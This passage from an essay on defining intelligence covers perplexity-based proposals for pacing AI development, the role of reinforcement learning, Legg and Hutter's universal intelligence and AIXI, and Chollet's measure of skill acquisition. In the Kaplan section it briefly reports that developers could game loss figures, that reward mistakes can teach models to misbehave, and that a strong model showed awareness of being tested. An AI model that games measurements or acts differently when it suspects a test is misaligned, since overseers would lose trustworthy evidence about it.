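These examples show that perfect prediction would require a great deal of inference, but not that a model with a lower loss reasons better. The loss is an average over all words, and most words do not require this kind of inference. In a novel of 100,000 words, a model that raises the murderer's probability from 1/8 to certainty reduces its total loss by three bits. A model that cannot identify the murderer, but predicts every word a thousandth of a bit better because it has learned the author's style, reduces its total loss by 100 bits.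 Early in training there are many such easy gains. As they run out, a larger share of the remaining loss may depend on inference. If so, a small drop in the loss of an already good model could reflect a large improvement in reasoning.

Predicting what a writer will say is also different from being right. In a text of schoolchildren's homework, the best predictor gives some probability to the wrong answer 371 for 17 × 23, because some children will forget to carry a digit. Pretraining favors likely continuations, but the correct answer to a hard question is often unlikely.

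### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to track AI progress. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a huge body of data. Pachocki says that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from progress on compression, and that perplexity could therefore provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

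The essay gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's code that was kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. These scores are equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement would shrink the compressed code by 23 per cent, though it looks modest given the difference in ability between the two models.

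Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, differ little in loss. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training, which is everything that happens to a model after pretraining.

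Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the steps a model writes before its answer for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

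Pachocki concedes that nobody knows what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky similarly said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small. The most important concession for the nature of intelligence is that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Writing out the steps helps a model solve hard problems, so perplexity does not capture at least one way of getting better at inference.

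Others noted that a model's prediction loss per token depends on how it splits words into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a word is three bits. If the word is one token, the loss is three bits per token, but if the model splits it into three tokens, the average is only one. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's predictions look better than they are. OpenAI staff answered that it is easy to adjust for this.

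### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own losses. Kaplan praised loss as a research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. To show this, Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports the following figures. The losses of one company's models cannot be compared with those of the other's.

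| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1's capability score is 15.5 points higher. For comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above its predecessor, Fable 5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based only on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, an internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4).

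Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product by changing the last phase of pretraining or training partly on another objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. But to lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse model or lie.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe. Developers would turn to heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, and mistakes in how that training assigns rewards can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models from the same generation, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, though Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The strongest of them also showed the most awareness that it might be taking a test. Kaplan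 would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capabilities.

Kaplan chose the pairs in the table to make a point, so they may not be typical. In a November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models in general improve without better prediction. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one. He then fitted a linear equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date. The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

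At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. This was 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models of the period, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds elsewhere, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer neatly to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into post-training. He got much the same result with web pages as with code, which answers the criticism of OpenAI's figures that newer models might do well on code merely because developers now train them on more of it.

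So over those 18 months, about half of the improvement was associated with better prediction. That link is strong enough to show that prediction is relevant to intelligence, but too weak for the two to be the same. A footnote in Ivanov's post points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z could in principle be arbitrarily capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur.

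### What reinforcement learning adds

If intelligence were the ability to predict text, GPT-4o and o1 would be equally intelligent, and GPT-4.5 would be more intelligent than o3. This is hard to accept because o1 and o3 are much better at solving problems. Intelligence could still be inference, though, since much of what o1 gained looks like inference. *An Alien Mind* (2026), an earlier essay by Pachocki, describes training reasoning models as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps, checks them, and tries another approach when one fails. McCarthy called this search for a conclusion the heuristic part of intelligence, and it counts as part of inference ability.

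The word "unlocking" suggests that the ability was already there. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by comparing models trained with reinforcement learning to the pretrained models they came from. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models solved more when each had hundreds. Reinforcement learning seemed to have made good answers more likely without adding new ones. By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) trained a small model for longer and found that it could solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. Both studies used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026, so it is unclear how far either result applies to current systems.

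Even if Yue and colleagues were right in general, reinforcement learning would still have improved inference. A student who writes 250 proofs of a theorem and cannot tell which one is correct has not proved it. A student who gets it right on the first attempt is better at inference, even though both wrote a correct proof.

Some of what reinforcement learning adds is not inference. Kaplan's list of what models learn at this stage includes being helpful and harmless. Models may also learn to follow instructions closely, use tools and keep going on a long task, all of which can raise a benchmark score. The gains in inference may be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on other metrics at about the time reasoning models appeared, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside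 tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on conditions like these. If that is the reason, the training improved inference of the kinds it rewarded more than inference in general. Epoch AI also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

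Given time to think, o1 assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than GPT-4o does, so a defender of the prediction view could reply that o1 does predict better, only not on a file of code. But this reply gives up perplexity on existing text, the measure that made the view exact. Perplexity depends on how much probability a model assigns to what people actually wrote, whereas under the reply a prediction is good if it is correct, whatever people would have written. "Prediction" then means little more than reaching true conclusions, and the claim that intelligence is prediction becomes the identity claim again.

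### Prediction and benefit

In a comparison of six definitions of intelligence published in January 2026, Chen argues that predictive ability is a better definition than most of the others but leaves out how predictions lead to action. Chen's alternative, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. To include creativity and planning in the definition, Chen distinguishes reactive predictions, which respond to something that has happened, from spontaneous ones, which a system makes unprompted.

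The hypothesis accounts for some of the cases above. Solomonoff induction is not fully intelligent, because it predicts as well as possible but cannot use its predictions. GPT-4o and o1 can be equally good at predicting and differ in how well they use their predictions, if we think of reinforcement learning as teaching a model to use them. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it.

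It is less clear who has to benefit. When a language model finds a proof, the mathematician who asked for it gains something, but the model may have no interests. If the user's benefit counts, a good barometer also has some of the second ability, because it helps the people who read it. If only the system's own benefit counts, we have to decide whether an AI system can be better or worse off before we can say how intelligent it is.

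Part of the ability to benefit from predictions is itself inference. A farmer who predicts a frost and covers the crops has also predicted that covered crops will survive. Apart from such reasoning about the effects of actions, the ability to benefit consists of having something to gain and the power to act. In Greek myth, Cassandra foresaw the fall of Troy, but Apollo's curse ensured that nobody believed her. She got no benefit from her predictions because she had no power to make others act on them, yet it would be strange to call her less intelligent for that.

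## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Cassandra's curse was bad luck. Someone who judges intelligence by results can allow for such luck by asking how well an agent would do in many different circumstances, most of which would not include a curse. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into an exact definition of intelligence. They did not mention inference in it, but the definition is precise enough for us to work out how much inference it requires.

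### One sentence from seventy definitions

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) list 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They identify three common features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combine these features into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

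Nine of the 18 definitions in the first group, including a statement signed by 52 experts, mention reason or reasoning, but none of the 18 by AI researchers does. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning. An agent that lacked one of these would do worse in some environments, so their definition covers them without naming them. It also allows for abilities that humans don't have. They reject the psychologist Lewis Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", because it only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking.

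In the longer paper, Legg and Hutter derive their sentence from ten definitions, chosen because they seemed to share a perspective. Terman's is not among them, so the survey doesn't show that everyone meant the same thing. Someone who started from the nine definitions that mention reason would have reached a different sentence. Legg and Hutter admit that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct. Theirs is a working definition in Wang's sense, and it has been influential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on a similar one in arguments about superintelligence, and critics object that it defines power rather than intelligence.

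### The formula

To make their definition exact, Legg and Hutter have the agent and the environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The reward takes the place of a goal, as treats do for a dog that can't be told which trick to perform. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

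The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards |
| μ | An environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward after any such history |
| E | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
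| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^−K(μ) | The weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1 |

Suppose one agent earns a reward of 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1 at every step. The first agent is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 steps but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000, so which did better depends on how much later rewards are worth. Legg and Hutter don't need a general rule for this. They limit the total reward in each environment to 1, and each environment's definition includes how that reward is divided between early and late successes.

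The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. They also mean that the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes equal weights, doesn't apply. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. Nothing in the data rules out 58, so people who answer 10 are relying on simplicity. With these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations score well on average. The weights therefore include a view of good inference that the one-sentence definition doesn't mention. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*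 (2025) describes the measure as a single number for performance in decision making, combined with a particular kind of Bayesian thinking.

Deep Blue scores very low. It gets a lot of reward in the chess environment, but that is only one fairly complex environment among many, and it gets little in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. This agrees with McDermott's view that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent, and the theorem prover would score badly for the same reason. An environment like Cassandra's, where nobody ever believes the agent, limits all agents about equally, so it has little effect on how they compare.

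Averaging also separates intelligence from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get each note only if you answer yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person is saying yes every time, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Yes was still the intelligent answer because the evidence supported it.

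### AIXI: inference plus choice

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter (2003) built it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by combining Solomonoff induction with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions when their results are uncertain. After a history h of actions, observations and rewards, AIXI does two things.

First, it calculates the probability of each environment, w(μ | h), which is proportional to 2^−K(μ) × μ(h), where μ(h) is the probability that environment μ would have produced those observations and rewards in response to those actions. This is Solomonoff induction with actions added.

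Second, it considers every possible action a, followed by every possible plan π for what to do afterwards, and calculates the expected future reward:

Σ w(μ | h) × V(π, μ | h, a).

It then takes the first action of the combination with the highest total. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes this out step by step, alternating between AIXI's best action and an average over the environment's possible responses. Shannon's chess method has the same structure but assumes the worst reply instead of averaging over replies.

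In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls learning and planning the two key elements of the theory. Logic and deduction have no fundamental role in it, though Hutter expects them to emerge where they are useful. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that optimal intelligence may be "nothing more than optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making". If so, intelligence is not the same as inference ability, because it also includes decision making.

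A defender of the identity claim could reply that most of the second ingredient is inference too. Calculating how much reward a plan would bring means drawing a conclusion from a model of the world, and several later designs replace planning with prediction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) analyses one of these, Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching for the best plan. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe another, AIQI, which doesn't model its environment. It uses past experience to predict how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random to explore. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes as close as one likes to the best possible performance, provided the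 correct way of predicting its rewards is among the hypotheses it considers.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, concludes that prediction could in principle handle most of what AIXI does. The agent must still take the action with the highest predicted value and sometimes try something new. This is little extra work, but an agent that doesn't do it can fail completely.

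AIXI is a theoretical limit that no computer can run, for the same reasons that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Its inference is also limited to environments that a computer could simulate. AIXI isn't computable, so it can never consider the hypothesis that the world contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

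### Two levers

A small example shows what each part contributes. In environment A, the left lever gives a reward of 0.9 at every pull and the right lever gives 0.1. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. Scores here are averages per pull instead of totals, to keep the numbers simple. The agent knows it is in one of these two environments but not which, and it can find out by pulling either lever once.

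| Agent | Average reward in A | Average reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Infers which lever is better and pulls it | approaches 0.9 | approaches 0.9 |
| Infers which lever is better but pulls at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Infers which lever is better and pulls the other one | approaches 0.1 | approaches 0.1 |
| Always pulls the left lever | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first agent may pull the wrong lever once. Over 100 pulls, that mistake would lower its average from 0.9 to 0.892.

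The first three agents infer equally well, yet their rewards range from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst, so good inference is not enough for a high score. This also holds for the full measure. Leike and Hutter, in a paper discussed below, describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that makes the same inferences but chooses whatever leads to the least reward. It has the lowest universal intelligence of any agent, and they point out that scoring so low is exactly as hard as scoring high.

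Many people would hesitate to call the twin stupid. If a woman knows which lever pays more but pulls the other because she doesn't want the money, we conclude that she has unusual goals. Universal intelligence assumes that every agent is after the reward, so it can't distinguish an agent that doesn't know how to get the reward from one that doesn't want it. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without pursuing anything, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This is plausible for an agent that acts at random, but much less so for the twin. Its failures are too consistent to be accidental, and anyone who watched it for a while could learn to do well by doing the opposite.

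In environment A, the agent that always pulls the left lever does as well as the agent that infers, or slightly better, because it never makes a mistake at the start. If A were the only environment, inference would add nothing. But when A and B count equally, any agent whose pulls don't depend on the rewards it has received averages 0.5, whichever levers it pulls. To do better, it has to respond to evidence. Inference is therefore necessary only because environments vary, so the phrase "a wide range of environments" implicitly requires the reasoning that the definition seemed to leave out.

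How much reasoning this brings back depends on what counts as inference. An agent that follows the rule "stay with a lever that gives a reward of 0.9, and leave one that gives 0.1" would do as well as the agent that infers, without ever concluding which environment it is in. Boghossian would not call that inference, though a statistician might. Leike and Hutter also prove that a program can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes by storing a long enough list of what AIXI would do in its early steps. Legg and Hutter accept such cases because they don't care how an agent gets its results.

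The levers also differ from the problems in most intelligence tests because the agent has to act to get evidence. An agent that never pulls the right lever may never learn what reward it gives, however well it reasons. Legg and Hutter compare their measure with the C-Test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo based on the same theory of complexity. The test consists of letter sequences to complete, such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. An agent could get full marks on it by predicting well, but Legg and Hutter write that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

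### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so universal intelligence requires a choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language and hence how many bits each environment takes to describe. Suppose there are only three environments, which take 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the others, while a generalist scores 0.5 in all three. The specialist's weighted total is 0.5 and the generalist's is about 0.44. On a second machine that reverses the code lengths, the specialist's total falls to 0.125 and the generalist's stays the same, so the choice of machine changes which agent is rated more intelligent.

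| Agent | Score if the lengths are 1, 2 and 3 bits | Score if the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, earning (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist, earning (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

The specialist is more intelligent on the first machine, and the generalist is more intelligent on the second. Neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. They had some reason to expect this, because the choice of machine does limited harm in Solomonoff induction.

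*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI may never recover from a bad starting assumption. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data eventually correct such an assumption. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions, and a bad assumption can stop it from ever taking the action that would correct it.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 and the right one gives 0.9. AIXI starts out 95 per cent sure that pulling the right lever even once would end all rewards forever, and assigns the remaining 5 per cent to the true rewards. The expected reward from the right lever is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 a pull, which is less than 0.1, so AIXI pulls the left lever. Both hypotheses predicted the reward it receives, so their probabilities don't change. AIXI will therefore keep pulling the left lever forever, predicting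 every reward correctly but getting a fifth of the average reward it would get by choosing levers at random.

Leike and Hutter call this kind of starting assumption a dogmatic prior. They prove that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, some reference machine makes AIXI stick to that behaviour as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so. AIXI can even do worse than chance at predicting a sequence. If the dogmatic prior commits it to a method that gets only every third binary digit right, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while coin tosses would be right half the time.

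The choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. If AIXI uses one machine and the scorer uses another, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The scorer can also rig the test against any particular version of AIXI. For example, an environment could give no reward ever again after AIXI's first action, but full reward forever after any other first action. If the scorer's machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, and agents that start with a different action score close to 1. Conversely, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, is almost perfectly intelligent on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is subjective and that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM" (the reference machine).

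These machines are contrived, and the results don't show that an ordinary programming language would give absurd rankings. Leike and Hutter themselves think such machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Requiring that a natural machine run an ordinary machine's programs with only a short translator would not exclude every dogmatic machine. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, one on which AIXI obeys whenever it expects a reward above 1/32 needs a translator of only about five bits. The test would also require choosing an ordinary machine, which is the original problem. Markus Müller had earlier tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists.

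Later attempts at repair fall into two groups, and the first group changes the agent. An agent that explores enough will eventually try the right lever, whatever its starting assumptions. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that approaches the best possible performance on average over time, whichever machine it uses. However, it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The standard is also lenient, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad. Kim and Lee's AIQI explores at random and meets a stronger version of this standard, which an agent that never acts at random cannot meet if the allowed margin is small enough. But the stronger version also compares the agent with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up, so a trapped agent would still meet it. With either agent, calculating Υ still requires choosing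 a machine.

Other proposals deal with the machine itself. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over all machines instead of choosing one, but proves that this gives the same class of starting assumptions, so the dependence remains. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it too. Agreement would let researchers compare their results, though it wouldn't show that the chosen weights were right. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training a predictor on a lot of data from sources that interest us. They also say that researchers could limit the measure to tasks of present and future human interest. This would make it more useful but less universal, since which agents count as intelligent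 would depend partly on human interests.

### Counting the cost of resources

Universal intelligence ignores how much computing an agent uses. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", takes it into account. Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small a share of the possible outcomes would be at least as good, by the agent's own standards, as the one it achieves. If only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the agent has exerted ten bits of optimization, since 1,024 is 2^10. "Cross-domain" corresponds to Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and learn to build either.

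In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky builds on some of the same definitions. He dismisses the dictionaries' and psychologists' entries in Legg's catalogue as "mere black boxes containing human parts", but takes the AI researchers' definitions more seriously. One of these is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, which defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

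Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why efficiency matters. Evolution works across many domains, producing wings, eyes and immune systems, but it does so by trying out variations on living things for millions of years, whereas an engineer can reject most bad designs without building them. Yudkowsky concludes that evolution is a powerful optimizer but extremely unintelligent.

Legg and Hutter had already considered adding a limit on resources and called it "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their measure favours agents that learn from little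 data, but not those that use little computing.

In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) adopts "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition of intelligence, while admitting that it is imprecise. Taken literally, this ratio gives strange results. Suppose a small program achieves 10 bits of optimization with one unit of computing, and a person achieves 40 bits with ten units. The program counts as more intelligent because it gets 10 bits per unit and the person gets only 4, even though the program can hit a target of about one in a thousand possible outcomes and the person can hit one in a trillion. AIXI, the most intelligent agent by Legg and Hutter's measure, would come last because it needs infinite computing. It makes more sense to give two agents the same resources and compare what they achieve.

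On that comparison, efficiency does seem to be part of what people mean by intelligence. In the domino puzzle, thinking of the colours earns more credit than trying every arrangement. Counting efficiency also gives inference a larger role. With unlimited time and no penalty for mistakes, an agent can often find a good action in any environment by trying everything. When time is limited or mistakes are penalized, it has to work out in advance which trials aren't worth making, which supports the core claim.

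But inference also uses resources. When the two lever environments are equally likely, an agent that infers earns about 0.9 per pull and one that always pulls left averages 0.5, so inference is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.4 per pull. If the left lever is better nine times out of ten, always pulling left earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and inference adds at most 0.08. In a sufficiently predictable world, always pulling left would be more efficient than inferring.

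## Intelligence as efficient learning

An agent might always pull the left lever because it has learned that the left lever gives more reward, or because a programmer hard-coded that choice. If the left lever really is better, the agent earns the same reward either way. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that the difference matters. He thinks that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and that nobody can tell from a skill alone how a system acquired it.

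### How to buy skill

According to Chollet, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like in two ways. The first is to build in knowledge of the task, or "priors". For example, an engineer could solve an IQ test puzzle and write a program that prints the answer. The engineer used intelligence to solve the puzzle, but the program needs none to print the answer.

The second way is to supply more training data. A program could store every situation it has seen, along with a good action for each, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar one. With enough recorded play, this program could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike the ones it had stored. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. One of them, OpenAI Five, beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000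 years' worth of practice, though it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions needed only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

This explains why so many researchers drew the wrong conclusion from chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it. We can judge people's intelligence by their skill because we know roughly what they started with and how much they could have practised. We can't judge a machine this way until we have accounted for its built-in knowledge and its training.

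### Chollet's formula

Chollet describes intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided the skills are valuable and involve some uncertainty. The formula for this is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)],

where the sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system up to the required level of skill.

| Symbol | Meaning |
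|---|---|
| Scope | The set of tasks over which the formula averages |
| ω | The value that whoever is measuring places on the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| Pr(C) | The probability that the system goes through training course C |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that gets all the training examples right |
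| P | Priors: the share of the solution that the system has before training |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information that the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution |

The solution here is the shortest program that performs the task at level θ. If a learner fails to absorb some information and has to receive it again, the repetition adds to E, so slow learners score lower.

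Generalisation difficulty is how much a solution has to differ from the shortest rule that fits the training examples. The greater the difficulty, the more credit a system gets for finding the solution. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the test item is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", this rule fails. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet concludes that intelligence takes more than fitting the simplest rule to the data. Solomonoff induction is consistent with this conclusion, because it gives some weight to the longer programs that fit, not only the shortest.

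Suppose two systems learn a new card game. Winning 80 per cent of games counts as solving it, and the shortest program that can do so is 1,000 bits long. The first system, the veteran, starts with 600 of these bits because its developers built in a lot of knowledge about card games. It picks up another 200 from practice, but it learns slowly and must receive them three times, for a total of 600 bits. It must work out the last 200. The second system, the newcomer, starts with 100 bits, picks up 400 from practice after receiving them once, and works out the other 500. For simplicity, the task has a value of 1 and each system has only one possible course of training.

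| System | P | E | GD | 0.8 × GD / (P + E) | Games won after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 95% |
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 85% |

The newcomer plays worse but is six times as intelligent by this measure. A system that started with the whole solution would have a generalisation difficulty of 0, so it would score 0 however well it played. Deep Blue in chess and the theorem prover in logic are both close to this case.

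The result depends on the threshold for solving the game. If the threshold were winning 90 per cent of the time, the newcomer would score 0 and the veteran would still score above 0. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems only at a level of skill that all of them can reach, so skill above that level doesn't affect the comparison. The measurer also has to choose the tasks and their values. Researchers can only estimate intelligence in this sense, usually with tests, because no computer can work out the length of the shortest program in every case.

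Chollet doesn't claim that this is the one true definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. The doubt seems justified, because the formula counts relevant knowledge against a system. An experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease at once would get less credit than a student who works it out from a textbook, yet most people would call both intelligent.

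The formula measures something very similar to inference ability, though it doesn't mention inference. A mind can be better at inference by reaching the same conclusions from less evidence. If we treat the solution as a conclusion, and priors and experience as the information the system used to reach it, then Chollet's efficient learner is better at inference in this sense.

### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

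Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which also makes learning central. For Wang, insufficiency means that the system has limited processing power, and that new tasks can arrive at any moment, have to be done in time, and can be about anything. Such a system can never be sure of finding the best answer, because the future may differ from the past and there isn't time to consider every possibility.

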